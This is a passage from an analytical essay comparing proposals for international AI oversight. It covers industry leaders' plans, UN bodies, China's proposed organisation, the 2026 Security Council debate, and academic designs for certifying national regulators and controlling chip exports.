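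Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the rest of his case without supporting it. A country can lead in model capability and trail in factories, energy or robotics, and Amodei does not say which lead counts or how large it must be. Bauschard also finds it inconsistent that Amodei fears AI will escape human control yet assumes the same AI would obey the Chinese state. And Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act, for instance against Taiwan, before that lead becomes permanent.

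A government that believes its rival is using an agreement to protect a lead has little reason to open its data centres for verification. Under Amodei's policy, China would accept limits while the United States works to deny it chips. Arms control between enemies has succeeded before, but usually when both sides had comparable arsenals and something to trade.

The American industry's response was unusually warm. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the call. Agreeing on a general aim was easy, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) already warned that putting it into practice would be harder.

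### Hassabis and separate institutions

In an October 2023 interview with the Guardian, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sketched a system of international oversight that gave different jobs to different bodies. He suggested starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reports on the state of climate science. He hoped an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would follow and do research on AI safety. He said there might one day also be an equivalent of the IAEA that audits AI systems.

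OpenAI's proposal of the same year gave all the functions to one authority. Under Hassabis's sequence, governments could begin with scientific reports, which require no access to laboratories, and leave the intrusive work for later. But if AI begins to improve itself within the two years that Anthropic mentioned, a body that audits "one day" may come too late. Amodei would start with the intrusive work, placing outsiders inside the company now and making an international arrangement afterwards.

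### National law in November

Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines American legislation based on most of his September plan. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government could also block risky training.

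These last powers deal with the gap in the June plan because they apply before release, but they would be unusually hard to enforce from outside. An inspector can estimate a building's computing power from its chips and electricity use. The waiting period, however, depends on when staff begin using a particular model for research, and only someone with access to internal records could check that. Enforcing the speed limit therefore depends on the embedded evaluators. Without them, the limit would rely almost entirely on companies choosing to comply.

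Amodei now described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, Anthropic had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. One can prepare for an emergency stop and still oppose using it, but the emphasis had shifted from pausing to regulated speed.

The international measures took up much less of the plan. Amodei still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety without loosening export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills Amodei supported to tighten those controls: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei also praised the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it cannot verify what either side says, since each learns only what the other chooses to report.

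### What the companies did together

The companies have tried to act jointly at least three times, and the results so far are voluntary. Company heads proposed a standards forum at the G7 lunch in June. OpenAI did most of the later work on the idea, and its September version left each government free to ignore the standards.

The standards body that OpenAI was developing with Anthropic and Google in September could write the details of the common safety standards that Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to adopt. The antitrust problem would make it hard for the body to limit the pace of development. OpenAI's plan placed industry bodies alongside CAISI, which suggests that the companies saw theirs as a supplier of technical rules, not a regulator.

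On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on “super intelligence” that came from the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms more critically as “Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves.” According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting, and the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

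Amodei saw the accord as support for embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord is domestic, and only its external audits would let outsiders see a company's conduct. Foreign governments would have no right to see the audit results.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term to describe Amodei's November plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already made a detailed case against the September version. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic because it would require competitors to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

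Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators would lack authority and independence. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose severe fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would soon apply to join the company. An evaluator whom the company paid equally well would depend on its money. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR “has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic’s discretion”.

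Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, and maintained that the company had tried to put caution before speed. His November plan is a better reply, because a company that simply wanted a lenient regulator would be unlikely to ask for all three of the following provisions. The plan would require embedded evaluators by law, so that a company could no longer send them away. It would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. It would also still allow a company that complied to be sued for harm it caused through lack of reasonable care.

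Legislation alone does not solve the problem of pay and careers that Karpf raises. Solving it also depends on who selects the evaluators, who funds them and whether they can publish what they find. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on state law and liability but has a more basic objection to Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic hopes to pull rivals towards better practice by leading the field, but he argues that this drives the race to superintelligence that the company wants to slow. He considers even the standard that Anthropic sets for itself “woefully inadequate”.

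### Where each leader would put the three functions

Amodei wants compulsory safety testing at national level and asks democracies only to make their standards compatible. He assigns the security of model weights to the companies and their government, and wants democracies to guard the supply of chips together. Verification would take place inside each company under national law. He also wants some form of verification between the United States and China, but has not said who would carry it out. *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed, calls for an international effort to build the tools for such verification. Hassabis's 2023 sketch gives international bodies the science, the safety research and eventually the audits, but does not mention guarding weights. Altman's 2026 plans keep only safety standards at international level.

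## The bodies proposed by the UN Secretary-General and by China

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has argued since 2023 for a global approach, whereas most of the company leaders would leave compulsory powers with national governments. He spoke in favour of an agency like the IAEA within weeks of OpenAI's first proposal. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a discussion forum, but neither can inspect anyone. China has proposed its own cooperation organisation. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects global regulation of AI, so any inspectorate would for now lack the consent of the country with the most frontier developers.

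### What Guterres asked for in 2023

At a press conference on 12 June 2023, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency “inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today” (China Daily, 2023). He added that he could set one up only with the member states, according to GNA's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’*. A Secretary-General can appoint advisers and press governments to act, but an inspectorate needs a treaty or something like it, because only a state can let foreign inspectors onto its territory.

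Five weeks later Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, through which states agree on standards for air travel. These bodies differ greatly in how much they intrude on states, and Guterres did not choose between them.

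The Secretary-General's aims for the entity were similarly broad. It would help countries get the most benefit from AI, reduce the risks, and “establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance”. It would also lend expertise to governments that lacked it and support joint research on AI for development. "Monitoring" comes closest to verification, but it could equally mean tracking the direction of the technology. He gave the entity no role in protecting model weights.

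Guterres recognised that AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material. Powerful models were already widely available to the public, AI tools could move around the world “leaving very little trace”, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. The difficulty of tracing AI tools is the most serious for anyone who wants to copy IAEA safeguards. Diverted uranium is missing when inspectors count the stock, but a thief can copy model weights without changing the original files. Because private companies lead the field, a government that agrees to inspections must also make them admit the inspectors.

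The Secretary-General left the decision to the member states and hoped they would make it at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. In the meantime, he would appoint an advisory board to set out the options.

### Why the advisory body did not recommend an agency

Guterres launched the advisory body in October 2023. He illustrated the past year's advances with an app that had made a video of him giving a speech in flawless Chinese, which he does not speak (*António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*).

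The body's interim report of December 2023, *Governing AI for Humanity*, put off the choice of institution and began with the work that institutions would have to do. It listed seven functions:

- assessing regularly where AI is heading and what it implies;
- making different countries' governance efforts compatible with one another;
- developing and harmonising standards, safety rules and frameworks for managing risk;
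- helping countries to use AI for economic and social benefit;
- cooperating on talent, data and access to compute;
- monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses;
- holding states and companies to agreed norms.

The third function and much of the sixth concern safety. The seventh includes verification, and the report put it last because it would require the strongest institution. The advisers did not rule out an eventual need for binding rules with enforcement. The list has no separate entry for protecting model weights and laboratories from theft.

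The final report, published in September 2024 under the same title, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to build capacity in poorer countries, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an international agency. The advisers preferred light arrangements that could adapt to a fast-changing technology. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, they thought states might have to consider a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

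That was a defensible judgement in 2024, when governments disagreed about how dangerous AI was and had no agreed limits for an inspector to check. But the report gave no measure of "more serious", and an agency takes years to build. If governments wait until the danger is plain to start negotiating, they may get inspectors long after they need them. The IAEA's Statute entered into force almost four years after Eisenhower's speech, and the treaty that obliged most states to accept safeguards came more than a decade after that.

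### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly adopted two of the recommendations in an August 2025 resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and produce a yearly summary report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments and other participants discuss how to govern AI and hear the Panel's findings. The resolution set the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

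Neither mandate includes a right to enter a laboratory, demand a company's records or test a model before release. The Panel can warn that a kind of model is dangerous, but it relies on evidence from others and cannot find out whether a company has withheld an alarming test result. Of the three bodies Guterres named as examples in 2023, the Panel most resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States voted against appointing the AI panel's members in February 2026, so American opposition extends beyond bodies with intrusive powers.

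Guterres treats the two bodies as a starting point. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his speech to the Security Council on 24 November, four months after the date set for the first Dialogue. He said that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence. He wanted governments to use both to agree on “common baselines for frontier AI systems” and on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and to work towards a risk-management framework with “credible and independent oversight”.

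The oversight the Secretary-General called for is closer to an agency than anything the General Assembly has created. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because societies held the makers to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard. He did not say who would oversee them, and national regulators do most of the oversight in all three fields.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

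China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China suggested basing it there. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, the organisation would promote practical cooperation on innovation, help developing countries build AI capacity, and align countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

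Common technical standards could include safety standards, so the third purpose overlaps with the safety function. The ministry's description included no inspections, limits on training or protection of model weights. The IAEA function closest to this proposal is the promotion of nuclear technology. Promotion attracts members because a country with no frontier developer has more immediate use for training courses and cheap models than for a right to inspect data centres in California.

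Like China, the UN advisers wanted to build capacity in poorer countries, so China's plan competes less with their recommendations than it may appear to. It does compete with the American-led forum that Altman proposed a year later, since both would offer access to technology and a role in writing standards. A government that joined both could face two sets of standards that no inspector enforces.

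### The leaders' call of 21 September 2026

Two days before the Security Council took up AI again, a group of governments asked for an institution with more of the IAEA's functions. The President of the Republic of Finland published their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which carries the names of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

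The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to “explore creating” an international institution that could set standards, “enable verification” and call states together once models pass certain capability levels.

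This proposal puts safety and verification in one body and leaves out security. Its wording is cautious. Governments would only "explore" the institution, and one that "enables" verification might do no more than approve measuring methods for national inspectors to use. Unusually, the body could also convene states, which would give governments a fixed occasion to decide on a response, such as a pause. But somebody would first have to establish that a model had crossed the threshold, and a company working in secret could delay that for a long time.

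### The Security Council session of 23 September

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the session during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The members heard from Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Bengio called the dangers “real and imminent” and told the members that none of them could contain the threat alone.

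Most of the requests concerned the safety function. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. These requests fit the voluntary standards that OpenAI had published two days earlier. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the companies' warnings to mean that “it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster”, and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in 2027.

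Amodei came closest to asking for verification. He urged governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models are capable of. States could break such an agreement, so somebody would have to check that they were complying. Verifying capabilities is partly a matter of testing, but a government could also use the same method to check a rival's claim that its model is harmless. Amodei did not propose a body to do either task.

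The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, made the broadest institutional request. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, 尚 and 谭 (2026) write that he wanted AI capabilities to develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Barrot compared the present to the start of the atomic age, when governments had to regulate nuclear technology to benefit from it and avoid the worst. His position was similar to that of the leaders' call, which France had not signed.

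Speakers hardly discussed security in the sense of guarding model weights and laboratories. Altman and Amodei warned that AI systems could get into the wrong hands, but press accounts of the session mention no request for the Council to act on theft. Altman's secure channels would protect messages about incidents but not the models themselves.

China and Russia did not support an inspectorate either. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against “petty” cliques that force others to take sides, and urged states to promote open-source models. Releasing a model's weights openly makes it available to countries that could never afford to train it, but also makes it impossible to secure the weights or track who runs them. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide for itself how people keep control of AI, and international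 dialogue to proceed by consensus among governments, which would let any one state block an inspection scheme.

The companies' conduct weakened their appeal somewhat. Altman and Amodei both told the Council that they would slow releases when they saw a threat, but ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week after their calls to pace frontier AI development. A company can reasonably make such a call and still release a new model if it has tested the model well. Outsiders had little besides the companies' word that they had done this testing, which helps show why governments might want verification.

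### The American rejection

In his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, Guterres urged leaders to regulate AI (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). Trump said the same day that the United States “rejects” a global attempt to regulate the technology. His reasons, according to ABC News, were that America was far ahead of China and intended to stay there, and that he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

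Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the position to the Security Council the next day. He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or “to constrain it with new global governance structure”. Instead, he offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits.

While this policy lasts, it rules out an agency with a right to inspect American developers. The IAEA can inspect a country only because that country has accepted an agreement, and an AI agency would need the same consent. The Security Council can impose obligations on states that have not consented, but the United States, as a permanent member, can veto any such resolution. The General Assembly could found an agency over American objections, but its inspectors would have no access to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The policy probably also rules out Chinese inspections,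 since China would have little reason to open its data centres to an agency that could not enter American ones.

Other governments can still cooperate on safety. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which the Dutch government published in November 2026, nine governments and nine companies agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories include Britain, France, Canada, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The American companies could sign even though the US government did not. They agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to have the means to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.

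The declaration leaves standards to “competent national authorities” and creates no inspecting body. It lists verification as an urgent priority but assigns it to nobody. On incidents, the signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements but left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, so the framework would not cover several of the most important laboratories.

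Agreements between two governments also remain possible. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same UN speech in which he promoted global rules. The United States has also discussed incident notifications with China. The US administration evidently accepts some international cooperation on AI when it can choose the partner and the subject. Such agreements could cover warnings of an attack or, in principle, the defence of model weights, which allies would be reluctant to discuss in a body with 193 members.

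Britain's plan for the G20 will test how far the rejection extends. Burnham told the Assembly that he would seek one set of global principles and standards to give governments the "transparency and access" they need to prepare for risks, as reported in translation in the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, which makes it a better place than Paris to reach the main developers. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors. Washington might accept voluntary standards like OpenAI's there, but "access" would be harder to agree on if it meant letting foreign evaluators test unreleased American models.

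On 30 November Burnham repeated that he wanted a G20 deal in 2027 and warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have “significant limitations” and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Common standards would therefore have to change as the science improved.

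The British government has not said whether the deal would cover the security function. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether the G20 presidency would give priority to the cybersecurity of AI systems and models. On 27 November, the minister promised cooperation on a broad range of opportunities and risks, and said full details would follow the G20 summit in Miami (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

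## Academic designs that certify national regulators

Company leaders and politicians have mostly described an international AI body in a few sentences. Academics have said more about who would check whom and what would make states accept the checks. In their most developed designs, which build on national regulators, an international organisation sets a standard and judges whether each country's regulation meets it. A country that fails loses access to foreign markets, advanced chips or both.

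### Four bodies for different jobs

In July 2023, two months after OpenAI called for a single authority, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed dividing the work among four bodies. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the proposal Demis Hassabis sketched that October drew on three of the same institutional models.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Ho and colleagues doubted that it would have enough research to work from. The climate panel's latest assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, and no comparable body of research existed on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might also dispute its conclusions. The UN's Scientific Panel has since taken on much of the work proposed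 for the commission.

The Advanced AI Governance Organization is the closest of the four to an "IAEA for AI". It would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues order the options for monitoring from least to most intrusive. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could review each state's regulation, as happens in aviation. Inspectors could also look for large data centres and enter them, much as they do under IAEA safeguards. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder with each step. They also worry that the organisation would write standards too slowly, that states would see little reason to join, and that it would struggle to decide which models to cover as frontier AI advances.

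One of the other two bodies, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop or buy advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly, somewhat as the vaccine alliance Gavi buys vaccines. Access could also reward states for accepting the rules. But many of these countries lack the infrastructure and training to use the technology, and distributing powerful general-purpose models may also spread dangerous capabilities. The other body, an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and access to the best models to study AI safety. It might draw safety experts away from the companies where they are most useful. The companies might also refuse access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights or learn how to rebuild it.

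Ho and colleagues judged that each of four tasks would help with only one of two problems. Standards and help in applying them would harmonise regulation, while monitoring and control over inputs such as chips would help with rivalry between states. They still gave all four tasks to the governance organisation, but did not argue that this grouping was best.

### Certifying the regulator

A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a whole system based on the middle option, reviewing national regulation. The two papers share several authors. The proposed International AI Organization would certify states, not companies, an approach the paper calls jurisdictional certification. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had used almost the same name for a body that would begin as a forum for debate and take on more of a regulatory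 role as its support grew.

The process begins with standards. The organisation, working with national regulators and companies, would decide what a country's AI law must contain at a minimum. As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need one for any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations. It would tell the regulator beforehand about the training method, data and hardware, and someone would evaluate the model's risks.
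- An AI company that trains models above a certain amount of compute would need one for itself, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance.
- The operator of a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too. It would have to account for the chips it bought, refuse unlicensed customers and report frontier training.

The figure of 10^24 was cautious even then, since training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly twenty times as much computation. The authors expected regulators to adjust the figure as training became more efficient.

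The organisation would then audit each country. Auditors would ask whether the country had written the standards into law, and whether its regulator had the staff and powers to enforce them. A country that passed would receive a certificate.

The certificate matters because certified states would restrict trade with countries that lack it. They would ban imports of products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to that country. Trager and colleagues thought trade law would permit this, because it lets states restrict trade for safety and essential security if they do not discriminate arbitrarily.

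In a stronger version of the proposal, a state must put these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. International punishment usually fails because each government would rather leave the cost to others. The stronger version makes punishment the default, so governments would have to act together to prevent it. The paper acknowledges a drawback, which is that if one very large market left, others could follow and the arrangement could collapse.

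### What aviation, shipping and banking contribute

All of these steps have precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how states oversee aviation and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it decides that the country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules. The International Maritime Organization audits states similarly, and foreign ports may detain or refuse ships from a state that fails its audit.

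The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, offers an example of a tougher audit. It checks what a country's laws say and whether they achieve eleven defined outcomes, and it puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. An AI auditor would need something similar, because a country can copy a model law and never enforce it.

Trager and colleagues are encouraged by the record of these bodies. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when states founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure is strong evidence that audits work. Aircraft and air traffic control improved greatly over those 75 years, and a country can comply with FATF's recommendations without reducing money laundering, which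 Trager and colleagues admit is hard to measure. The FATF figures do suggest that states will change their laws to satisfy an outside assessor when banks and trading partners pay attention to the result.

### Why the inspectors stay national

Trager and colleagues leave governments to regulate their own companies, mainly to protect secrets. Anyone who checks a frontier model thoroughly may learn how its developer built it. If international staff did this, states with weaker AI industries could use the organisation to learn the leaders' secrets, as some states are believed to have done through the IAEA. A national regulator would be a “firewall” between the company and foreign officials.

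They had two further reasons. A national regulator can act against a company without waiting for a divided Security Council. An AI agency would also have to inspect the states with the most advanced technology, which have the most to hide, whereas the IAEA can leave the nuclear powers largely alone.

The firewall would have gaps. If a company found a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the compute, an existing licence threshold would become ten times too high. The company's government could hardly explain why without revealing that the method exists. Trager and colleagues suggest handling such information as the IAEA handles intelligence from member states, with few readers, non-disclosure agreements and penalties for leaks. The organisation might also accept a recommended standard without hearing the reason for it. Trager and colleagues expect some states to withhold information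 anyway.

Small countries may have no one able to regulate an AI company. The organisation could monitor companies for any government that asked, and that government would keep the power to punish them. In the basic design, international staff would check companies only under this arrangement.

The proposal leaves the organisation's legal form open. The organisation could be part of the UN, an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies. It would not need a treaty to grant it powers, because countries would handle enforcement through their own trade laws. The proposal also suggests reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology.

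### Belfield's agency and its chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also starts from national regulation but gives the international body more to do. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, dated the paper September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. He proposes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades.

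The first is domestic law tied to compute. A government usually discovers what a model can do only after training, when someone may already have stolen or released it. The size of a training run is known beforehand, so Belfield uses it as a rough guide to danger. Above a threshold, which stood at 10^26 operations when he wrote, developers would face four duties that grow stricter with time:

- They would notify the government before training. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval.
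- They would report how they protect the model, and later meet compulsory security standards.
- Data centres would report large training jobs, and later accept audits.
- Developers would share safety test results, and later wait for independent testers and a regulator before release.

A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for frontier training.

The second institution, an International AI Agency, would set standards, monitor compliance and promote the technology's benefits, like the IAEA. Belfield expected it to grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes and the series of international AI summits. The institutes would test models and compare methods, and the methods they agreed on would become standards. Monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Remote technical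 checks could follow, and eventually visits to data centres, where inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield noted that the IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding.

Trager and colleagues' organisation would certify countries, while Belfield's agency would also monitor projects, meaning companies and their computing clusters. This is the main difference between the two proposals. Belfield considers it a difference of degree, and the optional monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose does narrow it.

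Belfield's third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would support the agency as the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the IAEA. Article III of that treaty forbids its parties to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material. Parties to the chip agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless the agency had found it compliant. They would begin by giving each chip an identity number and recording its owners in a registry. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could together supply the minimum information. The parties would then add random audits and, later, security features in the chips themselves. The agreement would affect fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

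The fourth institution would build AI. The United States, its allies and leading companies would pool money for computing clusters that might otherwise be too expensive, as allied governments did for the F-35 fighter aircraft. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners. If a pilot went well, manufacturers might sell their newest chips first, or even exclusively, to the joint project, and private developers would have to join it or train smaller models. Belfield argues that a project with a secure lead would face less pressure to cut corners on safety. He accepts that the joint project would concentrate power further, from perhaps four frontier projects to one.

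He also suggests that the agency could oversee this project. But he expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, so it would answer to much the same governments that owned the project.

### How an imagined state would earn its chips

Suppose Tarsia, an imaginary country with cheap electricity and no chip industry, wants a data centre with 100,000 of the newest chips. A local company has the money, but Tarsia has no AI law, and every manufacturer is in a country that has signed the chip agreement, so none may deliver that many. The company can still buy a few chips for ordinary work and keep using those it has. Within a few years its rivals abroad have much faster chips, and it cannot compete at the frontier.

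Tarsia's parliament then passes a law requiring developers to notify a new regulator before a large training run, assess the risks, protect the weights and submit the model for testing before release. The agency compares this law with the international standard, checks that the regulator can enforce it and arranges to monitor the planned data centre. It finds Tarsia compliant, the exporting governments approve the sale, and the registry records where each chip has gone.

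Two years later the regulator ignores a training run that the company failed to report, and the agency withdraws its finding. The 100,000 chips keep working unless the manufacturers have built in a way to disable them remotely, a feature Belfield considers. But Tarsia cannot buy the next generation until it has fixed the problem. Belfield relies on this restriction more than on any fine, because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile.

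Trager and colleagues' system would also put pressure on Tarsia in another way, because certified countries would stop buying products that contain its AI. That would matter more to a country with an AI industry to protect, and it could also affect one that makes its own chips.

Tarsia is an easy case because it wants to train frontier models, depends entirely on foreign chips and has nowhere else to buy them. Also, a company, rather than the government, committed the offence.

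### Belfield's replies to the IAEA's critics

After the first calls for an IAEA for AI, critics raised three main objections, and Belfield answers each of them.

The critics' first complaint was that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations would supply evidence about particular models where states were unsure. This is a good reason to begin with testing, as the safety institutes have done, but a weaker argument for an agency, because a government can accept the evidence and still reject the agency.

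Critics also say that nuclear material is physical whereas AI is software. Belfield answers that training a model requires physical infrastructure, even though the trained model may be intangible. He expected the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Inspectors could monitor a site like that, as they monitor the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

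That reply applies only to the training run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which ten training examples, costing under $0.20, undermined a model's built-in protections. No data centre audit would detect a job that small. Belfield also acknowledges that his proposals depend on progress continuing to require ever more compute. The case for those proposals would be much weaker if better methods let developers reach the frontier with much less compute, or spread training across many small sites.

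Belfield says that most assessments find the IAEA a success, though some critics call it a failure. He credits the agency with building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. His defence is fair on detection, but the IAEA's successes came under a treaty that most states had accepted, and the AI agency would have to start without one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the technologies differ greatly but argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because finding out that a nuclear policy would not suit AI is itself a lesson. This argument justifies studying the IAEA but does not settle whether to copy it.

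### A state that cheats for itself

Certification works best against a dishonest company in a country with an honest government. The auditors look at laws, budgets, staff and enforcement records, nearly all of which come from the government. If a regulator is weak, the auditors will probably see it in the records. But if the government has told the regulator to approve a favoured company's models regardless of test results, the records may look excellent. The auditors will have no records to check if an intelligence service is training a model at a site the regulator doesn't know about.

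Aviation is a poor guide here. A state that certifies unsafe aircraft harms its own passengers, and crashes are public. A secret training run might give the state an advantage and go unnoticed by outsiders. Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over air travel. They also quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspectors to lift inspectors and remarked that a notice saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less convincing. They use the remark to recommend their optional monitoring service, but it applies equally to the basic design, in which the owner's own government inspects.

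The paper suggests some remedies. The organisation could keep a register of AI chips and compare it with what each country reports. States could assess one another, as the United States does in aviation. They could even make trade depend on letting outsiders monitor individual companies. The authors expected this to be controversial, and it would remove much of the firewall.

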